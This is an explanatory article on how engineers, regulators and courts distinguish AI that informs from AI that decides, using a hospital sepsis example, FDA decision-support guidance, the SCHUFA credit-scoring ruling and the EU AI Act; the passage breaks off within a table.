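# The distinction between AI that provides information and AI that makes decisions, in safety and ethics

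## What it means for an AI system to inform or to decide

An artificial intelligence (AI) system informs when it detects, classifies, estimates or predicts something and leaves the choice of action to someone else. It decides when it selects among actions, whether or not it also carries them out. People disagree about whether a system that recommends an action for a person to accept or reject is informing or deciding. Engineers, regulators and ethicists rely on the distinction when they work out how closely people should watch a system, who is responsible for its errors, and what researchers owe to the people they test it on.

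A hospital might use software to monitor patients for sepsis, the body's dangerous overreaction to an infection. The software flags abnormal signs, such as falling blood pressure, and combines them with laboratory results to make a diagnosis. It then recommends a treatment, such as a drug that raises blood pressure, and runs the infusion pump that delivers the drug into a vein. Flagging and diagnosing look like informing, running the pump looks more like deciding, and recommending could be either.

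### Stages and levels of automation

The ward software's four jobs match a scheme from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided what a machine can take over into four functions, called the stages of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying the action out. The scheme was meant to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far. Its main criterion was the effect on the people who work with the machine, because automation changes a person's work as well as removing some of it. Reliability and the consequences of bad decisions were secondary criteria. For example, a nurse whose monitor raises alarms no longer reads every number, but now has to judge the alarms.

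Each stage also has a level of automation, which is how much of that stage the machine does, from none to all of it. The idea goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), an MIT technical report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles and mechanical arms. The practical problem was how much control to give the computer. Computers of the time could run such an arm for short periods under restricted conditions, while the operator watched, reprogrammed it and took over when necessary.

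One scale divides automation into ten levels. In choosing a treatment, for example, the doctor does everything at the lowest level. At successively higher levels, the software lists all the possible drugs, a few of them, or only one. Above that, it starts the drug it has picked once the doctor approves, or unless the doctor objects in time. At the highest level, it chooses and starts the drug without asking anyone. Diagnosis also has levels, from only plotting the patient's blood pressure over the day, to listing several possible illnesses, to naming one.

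In Parasuraman and colleagues' model, a single system can have a different level of automation at each stage. A hospital can let software diagnose without human input and still leave treatment entirely to the doctor. Or a doctor can diagnose without the software, enter the result, and let the software choose the drug and dose.

Two AI systems can't always be ranked by how automated they are. One program might diagnose a patient entirely by itself and stop there, while another makes no diagnosis but helps with the later step of choosing a treatment by offering the doctor a short list of drugs. There is no common unit for comparing full automation of the earlier step with partial automation of the later one.

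Scales with a single ladder lose this distinction. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps), draws on Sheridan and Verplank and adopts a five-level scale based on the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs everything the agent does. At the second, the user is a collaborator who plans and acts alongside the agent, and at the third, a consultant whom the agent asks for expertise and preferences. At the fourth, the user is an approver whom the agent involves only when a specified risk requires approval. The scale is a reasonable way to describe an agent as a whole, but it has no obvious place for automatic diagnosis followed by human treatment. Sheridan later remarked, with some concern, that people had taken his published levels more seriously than expected.

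A deeper complaint about the scheme is that it divides work between person and machine but neglects how well they work together. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) shifts the question from what the machine should do to what the human and machine should achieve together. It also draws on Ben Shneiderman's argument that a system can be both highly automated and highly controllable. For example, an infusion pump could adjust the dose every minute while the nurse sees the reason for each change, sets the limits and can stop the pump. The objection seems right to the extent that a high level of automation does not by itself show that people have lost control. But the stages remain useful for the narrower purpose of identifying exactly which job the machine has taken over.

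### A finer vocabulary

Arguments about informing and deciding use some terms that the four stages do not separate. Perception means registering what is there, such as a patient's low blood pressure and high temperature. Situation assessment means combining observations into a judgment of what is happening and what is likely to happen next, such as that the patient is developing sepsis and getting worse. Prediction is the forward-looking part of situation assessment. *Situational Awareness*, an overview from the engineers' professional body IEEE, describes it as projecting how the situation will evolve if no one acts.

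Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness* quotes a 1995 definition by the engineer Mica Endsley, who distinguished situation assessment, the process, from situation awareness, the state of knowledge it produces in a person. The distinction matters more when a machine does the assessing. A hospital, for example, can automate the assessment completely and leave nobody on the ward aware of the patient's condition.

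The remaining words concern what to do. A recommendation names an action, such as starting the drug. Planning puts several actions in order to reach a goal and usually allows for failure, for example by giving fluids now, checking the blood pressure in half an hour, and starting the drug if the pressure has not recovered. Action changes something in the world, such as when the pump runs.

### Four tests for drawing the line

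The vocabulary sorts functions but does not settle where informing stops. People use at least four tests for that, often without saying which.

An AI system's output can describe a situation ("sepsis is likely") or prescribe an action ("start the drug"). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency drew one of its boundaries close to this distinction in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. Its Level 1A covers any augmentation of the information that a pilot or controller receives, from sorting it to predicting from it. Level 1B begins where the system supports the person's choice of a course of action. If the same levels were applied in a hospital, a sepsis forecast would stay in Level 1A however complex the model behind it.

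Anyone can apply this test by reading the screen, but the result depends on wording that a developer can easily change. Replacing "give drug A" with "patients like this one survive more often on drug A" turns the instruction into a description, and the doctor will probably do the same thing in either case.

**Who selects among the options?** Whether the person has a real choice matters more here than how the output is worded. American rules on medical software lean this way. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, and *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), interprets the exemption. According to a summary by CITI Program, which provides research ethics training, exempt software may inform or influence a clinician's judgment but may not replace or direct it.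 A prioritised list of treatments typically qualifies for the exemption.

FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* reports that software falls under the FDA's device rules if it gives a "specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive." This covers a single diagnosis as well as a single drug recommendation, even though a diagnosis only describes the patient's condition. The FDA softened its position in January 2026. According to National Law Review, the agency still holds that a single recommendation brings software under device rules, but it does not intend to enforce them when that recommendation is the only clinically appropriate option and the software meets the other criteria. This makes some sense, since a doctor with one reasonable option has nothing to choose between, but it leaves open who determines that there is only one.

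EASA is less strict about single suggestions. It counts a proposed radio frequency, which the pilot confirms or amends, as support for the pilot's decision. It also counts a system that shows only some of the possible alternatives as support. By that standard, software could discard nine out of ten treatments before the doctor sees them and still count as support, even if the best treatment was among those discarded and the doctor never had the chance to choose it.

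The FDA's exemption also depends on more than whether software informs or decides. Software that analyses a medical image or a signal from a measuring device falls outside it in either case, according to the law firm Cooley's note *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Ward software that reads a bedside monitor's signal could be a regulated device for that reason alone, even if it only raised flags.

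One test is whether a human must act before the system's output takes effect. By this test, if a doctor must sign the order or a nurse must press a button, the software has informed and a person has decided. If the software drives an infusion pump directly, the software has decided. An inspector can check this from the wiring, which is a large practical advantage.

This test gives odd results when the person has already chosen. Suppose the doctor picks the drug and the dose, and the pump delivers them automatically. No human act follows the doctor's instruction, but few people would say that the pump decided anything. EASA's text is inconsistent on this case. In its overview, the user carries out all actions at Level 1. A later note permits automatic action at Level 1 and calls it irrelevant to the classification, but the same passage then places automatic execution of a course of action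 in Level 2A, even when the user made the decision. The inconsistency is understandable, because the stage model treats selecting an action and carrying it out as separate functions, while this test combines them.

Some legal definitions of a decision depend on how often a system's output settles the result in practice. The rate at which people follow the output is an ambiguous measure of this. Suppose doctors accept 95 of 100 drug recommendations. If they would have ordered the same drug without the software in 80 of those 95 cases, the software changed 15 orders. If they would have accepted any recommendation it displayed, it settled all 95. The hospital's log looks identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires finding out what the doctors would have ordered without the output, or with a different one.

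Aviation has a similar test. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that a tool needs formal qualification if people rely on its output in safety-related work without full, independent verification. If someone does verify the output this way, the tool may not need qualification. The test is the same whether or not the output is a description. EASA also warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

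The table applies the four tests to versions of the ward software.

| Arrangement on the ward | Describes or prescribes? | Who selects the treatment? | Human act before the drug flows? | Does the output settle the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software names a diagnosis; hospital protocol fixes the drug; a nurse gives it | Describes | Whoever wrote the protocol | Yes | Almost always |
| Software ranks five drugs; a doctor examines the patient and picks | Prescribes, weakly | The doctor | Yes | Sometimes |
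| Software names one drug; a hurried doctor clicks "accept" | Prescribes | The doctor on paper, the software in practice | Yes | Almost always |
| A low-pressure alarm makes the pump raise the dose | Describes | Whoever wrote the rule | No | Always, unless someone intervenes |

The arrangement with the protocol is hard to classify. By two of the tests the software informs, because its output is a plain description and a nurse stands between the screen and the patient. But the diagnosis fixes the drug, so a wrong diagnosis will almost always reach the patient. When the concern is harm to patients, how often the output determines the result matters more than how it is worded. That frequency is also the hardest thing to know in advance, because it depends on the ward, while wording, options and wiring are visible in the design. The same software may determine nearly every result at three in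 the morning, when one junior doctor is on duty, and far fewer at noon.

It is also hard to decide what to classify, because the ward software is one product with four functions. EASA gives a system the highest level it reaches at full capability, regardless of how the crew uses it on a given day. It also tells applicants not to split a system into small functions, because they might then classify it too high based on functions the user was never meant to supervise. Under the highest-level rule, the ward software takes its label from the pump. For most arguments about responsibility, it is more useful to consider the functions separately and ask which one went wrong.

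### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine fails to report. A doctor might order a drug for sepsis because the screen shows sepsis, although the chart points to internal bleeding. A nurse might overlook a patient who is getting worse because no flag appeared. These mistakes need not come from laziness, since people have a fair reason to check software less when it has been right for months, and they may not have time to check. The FDA warns that the bias can lead clinicians to over-rely on software recommendations, especially when time is short. JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* notes that software for time-critical decisions remains under device regulation. Clinicians can over-rely on a flag or a diagnosis as well as on a recommended drug, so a system that only provides information can still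 determine what happens. Measuring how much each stage of automation affects people requires experiments.

The usual view is that if the ward software only informs, the hospital should check its accuracy and the doctor is responsible for the treatment. If the software decides, on this view, the hospital also needs human oversight, which means that a person can understand, check, reject or stop what the software does, and more of the responsibility moves to those who built and installed it. When researchers test the software, the distinction also affects whom an ethics committee, which reviews research on people before it starts, tries to protect. This could be the doctors who receive the output, the patients whose treatment it may change, or both.

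## The view that AI should supply information and people should choose

Some engineers, ethicists and lawmakers hold that AI should work out what is happening and people should choose what to do about it. On a hospital ward, for example, software could combine the readings from every monitor to estimate each patient's chance of sepsis, while a doctor still chose every treatment. People who hold this view are often keen on automation. They want machines to do as much of the noticing and analysing as they can do well, and object only when a machine makes a choice with serious consequences.

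*Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) describes REsCUE, an executive coaching tool that follows this approach closely. It flags behaviour that departs from the usual pattern and leaves the coach to interpret it. On the ten-level scale of automation, its designers put it at level 10 for gathering and analysing information and at level 1 for choosing and acting. They think this split explains why coaches liked the tool. That may be right, but coaching is a low-stakes test of the split, since misreading a client's behaviour there doesn't put lives at risk.

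Parasuraman and colleagues, who devised the four stages of automation, gave milder advice. According to the review *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024), they recommended low to moderate automation of choosing and acting when the stakes are high. They worried that a machine might fail and a person who had not been actively involved would have to take over. This level of automation still allows software to give advice. Software that suggests a single option is at level 4 of the scale, as is the cockpit alarm that calls out "pull up!", because the pilot still has to fly the climb. A hospital could therefore follow this recommendation and use software that names one drug, but a pump that starts the drug by itself would be much harder to justify.

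### Routine savings and rare failures

The safety argument is that automating a choice saves work when the machine functions but leads to worse results when it fails. A doctor who has to choose the drug reads the chart and so already knows the patient when something goes wrong, while one who has watched software choose correctly for six months may have to work out the patient's condition from scratch, with less practice and little time. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares this to felling trees, where the higher the tree, the harder it falls. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (2025) cites a pooled analysis of experiments that found this pattern.

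Whether the saving is worth the risk depends on the expected cost of a failure, which is its cost multiplied by its probability. Suppose that letting the software choose the treatment, instead of only informing the doctor, saves $10 of the doctor's time per patient. The software fails for one patient in 1,000. The doctor catches 80% of these failures when the software only informs, but only 30% when it chooses. Each uncaught failure does $50,000 of harm.

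If the software chooses, an extra 50% of its failures get through. The expected extra harm per patient is 0.001 × 0.5 × $50,000, or $25. That is more than the $10 saving, so the doctor should keep the choice. If a failure did only $5,000 of harm, the expected extra harm would be $2.50 and the hospital should automate the choice.

More reliable software weakens the argument. If the software failed for only one patient in 10,000, the expected extra harm would fall from $25 to $2.50 per patient. The doctor might check such software even less. But if the doctor went from catching every failure to catching none, the extra harm would still be only $5 per patient, which is below the saving. With software this reliable, the argument holds only when a failure is catastrophic. If each missed failure caused $5 million of harm and the doctor missed an extra half of the failures, the expected extra harm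 would be $250 per patient. This is why the advice to keep people choosing usually comes with the condition that the stakes are high.

This calculation leaves out the doctor's own mistakes. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, gave a fuller criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect a failure. It is based on how often each misses failures or raises false alarms, the benefits of right answers and the consequences of wrong ones, and how common failures are.

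The same method works for sepsis. Suppose one patient in 100 has it. The doctor misses 20% of these patients and treats 5% of those without it. The software misses only 5% but treats 15% of those without it. If a miss costs $100,000 and an unnecessary treatment costs $500, the expected cost per patient is about $225 with the doctor and $124 with the software, so the software should decide. But if an unnecessary treatment costs $2,000, because the drug has bad side effects, the expected cost is about $299 with the doctor and $347 with the software, so the doctor should decide.

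The doctor and the software were equally accurate in both calculations. The calculations differed only in the harm assigned to treating a healthy patient, and testing accuracy can't determine how bad that is.

### Who should weigh the values

A diagnosis is right or wrong, even if nobody knows which at the time, but a choice of treatment also depends on how much the outcomes matter. Two doctors might agree that a patient has a 30% chance of sepsis and still disagree about starting a drug with serious side effects, because one of them is more worried about the side effects. Software that recommends the drug has a judgment about how much the side effects matter built into it, and the patient may not share that judgment.

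The moral argument for human choice is that if a decision involves weighing someone's risks and interests against other things, the people affected are owed a person who does the weighing. They can tell that person what matters to them, ask for reasons and complain if the reasons are bad. Human choice is also fairer to the doctor. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* argues that people should have control over the decisions for which others hold them responsible, especially when the stakes are high.

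In *Ethical Applications of AI to Public Sector Problems*, Kaplan-Moss (2024) makes a version of this argument about government. He drafted it in 2021 while working for an investment studio that built public-sector start-ups. He divides AI into assistive and automated kinds. Assistive AI, such as a car's blind-spot warning, processes information in ways or amounts that people can't and presents the result to a person who acts. Automated AI, such as a self-driving car with no steering wheel, also acts on the information itself, without human input or oversight.

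Kaplan-Moss does not think assistive AI is always better. He judges a self-driving car by how much safer it is than the driver it replaces. But he considers full automation unethical in public services, because algorithms often carry human bias and mistakes there can kill people. A company can decide that some rate of failure is acceptable, but citizens expect fairness from their government.

The point about failure rates seems weak, since a benefits office with no computers also makes mistakes and has biased officials. Bias can also pass through an assistive system, because a caseworker who sees the word "suspicious" next to a name starts from that suspicion. But an applicant who missed a deadline while in hospital can explain this to a human caseworker, who can decide that the rule shouldn't apply. This only helps if the caseworker has the time to listen and the authority to make an exception.

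Kaplan-Moss also objects to some AI systems that only supply information. He thinks public bodies should refuse software that predicts social outcomes, such as who will commit another crime, because its predictions are no better than guesswork and its training data are biased. Leaving sentencing to a judge would not satisfy him, because he thinks the judge should not be given these predictions at all.

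His two categories leave out software that recommends an action for a person to approve. This software needs human input to act, so it isn't automated in his sense, but it does more than process information. The moral argument seems to count against it to the extent that the recommendation settles a question of values before the person sees that question.

### Evidence and bare verdicts

Showing people evidence also has a practical benefit, because they can catch errors that a bare verdict would hide. If ward software displays only "start the drug", the nurse has no particular reason to doubt it. If it instead displays "blood pressure 70 over 40, falling for ten minutes", the nurse may notice that the cuff has slipped off the patient's arm, which the software could not detect.

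This is a good argument for showing evidence but a weak one against recommendations. Software could display the falling blood pressure and recommend the drug on the same screen, and the nurse could still spot the problem with the cuff. The recommendation might make the nurse less likely to look, which experiments could test. If it doesn't, the practical argument is compatible with any amount of advice, as long as the software also gives its reasons.

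### The Cures Act

American law on medical software roughly follows this view. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted several kinds of software, including decision-support software, from the FDA's device rules, which can require a review before sale. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018) notes that some of this software was arguably never under the FDA's authority, partly because constitutional protection of free speech limits how software can be regulated. Congress also required the health secretary to publish a report every two years on the risks and benefits of the exempt software, according to the FDA.

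To qualify as exempt decision support, software must meet four criteria:

1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as symptoms, test results or treatment guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
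4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

Both criteria about data use the word "analyse", one for something the software may do and the other for something it may not. FDLI's *21st Century Cures Act Provides (Some) Clarity on FDA's Regulation of Software* says this makes the scope unclear. The FDA resolves the conflict by looking at the kind of data. One blood sugar result from a laboratory is medical information, but a stream of readings from a glucose sensor is a pattern. The agency acknowledges a continuum between the two. It counts five consecutive heartbeat intervals from a portable heart monitor as a pattern.

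The criterion about recommendations covers only advice to professionals. Software that recommends an insulin dose to a diabetic patient is a device, however clearly it shows the basis for the dose. This fits the practical argument, because a patient usually can't check the advice as a doctor could.

The exemption depends mainly on whether the professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. The FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for, which data it uses, and how they built and tested it. It also recommends that they give the professional the relevant facts about the patient and note any missing data.

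In two of the agency's examples, software ranks approved drugs for a patient by searching a database of clinical studies. The cancer version is exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and identifies those that best match the patient. The depression version does the same job but doesn't provide the full reports or identify the closest matches, so it is a device. Both versions are prescriptive in the sense that they rank actions, but they are treated differently because only the cancer version lets the doctor work out why one drug came first.

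The criterion concerns what the developer means the software to make possible. A doctor who has the full study reports may never open them.

### The January 2026 revision

The FDA has changed its position on how far the exemption goes. The law firm Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* (2022) reported that the FDA's 2022 guidance significantly narrowed the exemption compared with a 2019 draft and excluded software for time-critical decisions. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions with no clear basis in the statute and was holding back innovation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

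The agency replaced that guidance on January 6, 2026, without asking for public comment, which FDA Law Blog called unusual for changes of this size. It reissued the new guidance on January 29 with a minor correction.

The FDA's 2022 guidance had no exception for software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The new guidance has one, which covers, for example, software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. FDA Law Blog points out that the FDA could have reinterpreted the law to exempt this software outright. Instead, it is only declining to enforce the rules, so it can change its mind later.

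The agency made a similar change for risk scores. In 2022 it treated a patient's probability of having a disease as a specific diagnostic output, which made the software a device. The new guidance drops that statement and lists several risk scores among the products the agency does not intend to regulate. Risk scores fit the policy awkwardly, because a 12% risk of a heart attack isn't an option a doctor can choose.

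The FDA still regulates software for urgent decisions, and gives a sepsis alarm as an example. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble can avoid enforcement, but the same software can't if it predicts risk over the next 24 hours. Software that sorts patients with back pain into treatment pathways can avoid enforcement if the pain is chronic, but not if it comes from a recent injury. Nobody outside the agency knows how far beyond 24 hours a prediction must extend to avoid enforcement.

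The FDA's reason did change. In a presentation for the agency, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained that the FDA no longer considers urgency when interpreting what counts as a recommendation. It now considers urgency when judging whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation, since a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time. FDA Law Blog notes that this makes no practical difference, because the software was already a device. But the new reason is clearer. A sepsis alarm leaves the choice of treatment to the doctor, and the FDA regulates it because the doctor may not have time to question it.

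Developers can now explain their general approach in a summary, with detail suited to the user, and should avoid overloading the reader. FDA Law Blog welcomed the change as good for companies with complex algorithms or trade secrets. It could also help doctors, who are more likely to read a short explanation than a long one. But it also makes it easier to meet the review criterion with an explanation too general to reveal a mistake.

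### Regulated perception and unregulated advice

The law is often strictest about software that only perceives, which it would regulate least strictly if it simply followed the view that machines should inform and people should choose. The table shows how the FDA treats several of its own examples, assuming that each meets any criteria not at issue.

| What the software does | Describes or prescribes? | Treatment under the 2026 guidance |
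|---|---|---|
| Highlights abnormalities in a medical image | Describes | Device |
| Raises a sepsis alarm from the patient's record | Describes | Device |
| Predicts heart trouble at some future time from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Describes | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms and history | Prescribes | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |
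| Ranks treatments for glaucoma, an eye disease | Prescribes | Exempt |
| Suggests several intravenous fluids from daily blood results | Prescribes | Exempt |

The FDA treats software that reads a scan as a medical device, even if it only measures a shadow on the lung. But if a radiologist reads the scan and writes up the findings, software that turns those findings into a draft report with a specific diagnosis can avoid FDA enforcement. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, quoted in Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, expected the revision to have little effect on traditional radiology AI because that software reads the images itself.

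Congress left software that analyses images and signals under device rules partly because it had been there for many years. The need for independent review only partly explains the decision, since a radiologist can look at a highlighted spot and judge whether it is a tumour, which is probably easier than checking a ranking of cancer drugs against clinical studies. That need is a better explanation for genetic data, which few doctors could read unaided.

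A better defence is that errors in perception are hard to catch later. If software misreads a scan and the result goes into the patient's record, every doctor and program that uses the record starts from the mistake. A doctor can check a treatment recommendation against the record, but that doesn't help when the record is wrong. On this reading, the FDA checks the software that produces the facts and leaves doctors to check the software that gives advice about them. Machines can still do most of the perceiving, because classifying software as a device lets the agency demand evidence that it works without forbidding its use.

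Risk scores fit this division badly. A doctor can see which facts went into a 12% risk of a heart attack, but it takes a study of many patients, not just one, to tell whether the figure should have been 25%. FDA Law Blog, which says the FDA was often too cautious about low-risk software, warns that risk scores and likely diagnoses could endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them.

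## The view that advice which settles the outcome is a decision

Some judges, regulators and legal scholars think an AI system makes a decision whenever its output determines what happens to someone, even if the output is only a number and a person acts on it. On this view, hospital software that names a diagnosis makes a decision if a protocol sets the drug for each diagnosis, but only provides information if doctors often overrule it.

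The main argument for this view is that the form of the AI's output makes no difference to the person affected. A patient who gets the wrong drug is harmed just as much if the screen showed a diagnosis instead of an order. Developers could also easily evade a rule based on wording by rephrasing instructions as descriptions.

The view needs a threshold, because almost any information affects some decisions. A forecast of heavy snow can lead an airport to close, but few people would say that the forecaster closed it. European privacy law sets the threshold by how much the recipient relies on the output, while European AI law sets it mostly by how the developer intended the output to be used.

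### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a German company that tells banks and other clients how creditworthy people are. It groups a person with others who have similar characteristics and uses that group's past behavior to calculate the probability that the person will, for example, repay a loan. This probability is the person's score.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some she said was wrong. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, saying they were trade secrets. It also said that it only sent information to its clients, who made the actual decisions.

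OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in 2020, and she appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to have a human intervene, give their own point of view and contest the result.

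The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) went through three conditions for Article 22 to apply:

1. **There must be a decision.** The GDPR does not define the word. The court read it broadly enough to include the calculation of a person's creditworthiness.
2. **It must rest solely on automated processing.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA was profiling people, which in the GDPR means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as their finances, health or behaviour.
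3. **It must affect the person significantly.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer asked a bank for a loan, too low a score led the bank to refuse in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that this was enough.

The court concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when starting, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The ruling surprised many companies. A bank employee had made the final decision in this case, and companies had generally assumed that having a person do so kept them outside Article 22 (Noguera, 2024, *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*).

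The Court of Justice of the European Union also had a practical reason for counting the score as a decision. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. If only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA would have that information but no duty to give it to OQ. The bank might have the duty, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so OQ might be unable to get an explanation from either company. The court called this a gap in legal protection and thought that reading "decision" so narrowly would let companies get around Article 22.

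Under the ruling, SCHUFA's credit scoring was lawful only if it fit one of the three exceptions. German law might have provided one, but the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts, because the relevant provision regulated the use of scores, not their production.

### What "almost all cases" shows

The finding that banks nearly always refused people with low scores doesn't by itself prove that the scores influenced the banks, which might have refused almost the same people without seeing them. The legal test partly avoids this problem because it depends on whether the bank draws strongly on the score, not only on whether its decision matches the score.

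The finding also covers only low scores. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and 200 of them have low scores. The bank refuses 196 of them. It also refuses 300 of the other 800, because their incomes are too small or they already have large debts. The score almost determines the outcome for the 200, but for everyone else it is one consideration among several. It is unclear whether SCHUFA has made a decision about all 1,000 people or only about the 200. The court's wording, which refers to how strongly the bank draws on the score, could support either answer.

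### Objections to the ruling

A bank that refuses everyone with a score below 90% has chosen that cut-off. A score of 85.96% does not itself require refusal, and another lender might accept it. So the bank seems to have made the real decision when it set the cut-off, and SCHUFA only reported which side of it OQ fell on.

This is a good argument that the bank decides part of the outcome, but it doesn't rule out that the score also determines part of it. The cut-off is the same for every applicant, so OQ's own result depended on her score. If some of SCHUFA's data about her was wrong, as she alleged, correcting the cut-off would not have been the right remedy. When two organisations each settle part of an outcome, it seems reasonable for each to answer for the part it controls.

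A more practical objection is that a scoring company can't control how its clients use its scores. Banks, landlords, employers and insurers all use credit scores. Suppose one bank automatically refuses anyone below 90%, while another treats the score as one of 20 factors. SCHUFA gives both banks the same score for the same woman. Under the ruling, SCHUFA has made a decision about her in the first case and perhaps not in the second. Verfassungsblog notes that the ruling is hard to apply because some of the GDPR's duties to inform people arise before the company processes their data, when it may not know who will use the score or how.

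A scoring company could ask its clients how they use its scores, or restrict that use by contract, although it would struggle to check what they do. Verfassungsblog suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision. It cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit agencies to disclose scores to consumers, along with the key factors that lowered them, regardless of how anyone will use the scores. Treating every score as a decision is a much easier rule to follow, but it gives up the idea that a score's effect makes it a decision, since a score that every bank ignored would also count.

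The test could also cover too much. Doctors draw very strongly on blood sugar readings from automatic laboratory machines, but it would be odd to say that the machine had decided to give a patient insulin. Article 22 limits this problem somewhat, because it applies only to automated processing of personal data, and the ruling itself was about credit scores. A blood sugar reading is also less of a judgment about a person than a prediction of their behavior is. But a sepsis risk score is a prediction about a person, and if it nearly always triggers treatment, it is hard to see why the court's reasoning would not apply. Noguera expects the ruling to affect health care, insurance, housing and employment.

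Some people would add that following good advice is still a choice. A doctor who accepts a specialist's opinion 99 times out of 100 is still the patient's doctor, and may have excellent reasons for agreeing so often. This is right about the doctor's responsibility, but it matters less for the patient's protection. If the specialist is wrong, the patient needs a way to get the mistake corrected, whether or not the doctor was reasonable to accept the opinion.

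Under the ruling, the better a score is, the more likely it is to count as a decision, because banks will rely on it more. The rules don't cover a worthless score that everyone ignores. Though this looks perverse at first, it seems acceptable if the aim is to protect people from the consequences of scores, because an ignored score doesn't affect anyone.

### Later rulings

Two later cases applied the ruling more widely. In December 2023 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to software that the public employment service had planned to use to sort jobseekers by their chances of finding work. Advisers would have made the final decisions. The court held that the sorting could still be an automated decision if it largely determined how the advisers treated people, and sent the case back to a lower court to examine whether it did. The software and the advisers belonged to the same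 organisation, so no outside scoring company held information that the decision-maker lacked.

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on what a person can learn about such a decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If Dun & Bradstreet claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the regulator or a court, which would weigh its interests against hers. SCHUFA had given OQ only a broad outline and refused the rest, citing secrecy. The ruling makes that response harder to defend.

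Neither case establishes how strong the influence has to be. A company still doesn't know whether a score that settles 70% of its clients' decisions counts as a decision itself.

### Four exemptions in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, handles the same problem in advance by putting the heaviest duties short of a ban on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that an outside body must check under other EU laws. Others are high-risk because the developer intends them for a listed use in one of eight areas, including employment, education, policing, migration and access to essential services such as credit.

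Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some systems on that list. The idea behind it is that a system poses little risk if it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. An explanatory passage in the Act describes this as having no impact on the substance of the decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. The developer does not have to measure this influence. It has to show that the system meets at least one of four conditions:

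1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning loose text into a table or detecting duplicate documents.
2. It improves the result of work that a human has already completed, such as polishing a text that someone has written.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. For example, it could flag that a teacher has graded one class unusually harshly.
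4. It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or searching files.

None of these exemptions applies to a listed system that profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, so software that scores people's creditworthiness would ordinarily be high-risk regardless of how its clients used the scores. SCHUFA's defence that its clients made the decisions would not help it here.

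The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on May 19, 2026, interpret the exemptions narrowly. For instance, an improvement may clarify or refine a human's work but may not materially change the result. Software that checks an official's finished decision and proposes a different one does not count as an improvement.

The exemption for preparatory tasks comes closest to the distinction between informing and deciding. Under it, the Commission would allow software to give an official general information that supports a decision. The exemption does not apply if the software produces a specific recommendation or an evaluation of the individual case, because the Commission considers that role decisive. The Commission therefore treats a case-specific recommendation as materially influencing the decision regardless of how often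 officials follow it, and it treats an evaluation the same way even if it recommends nothing.

The table shows some of the Commission's examples of software that could be exempt, and changes that would end the exemption.

| Type of software | Could be exempt if it | Loses the exemption if it |
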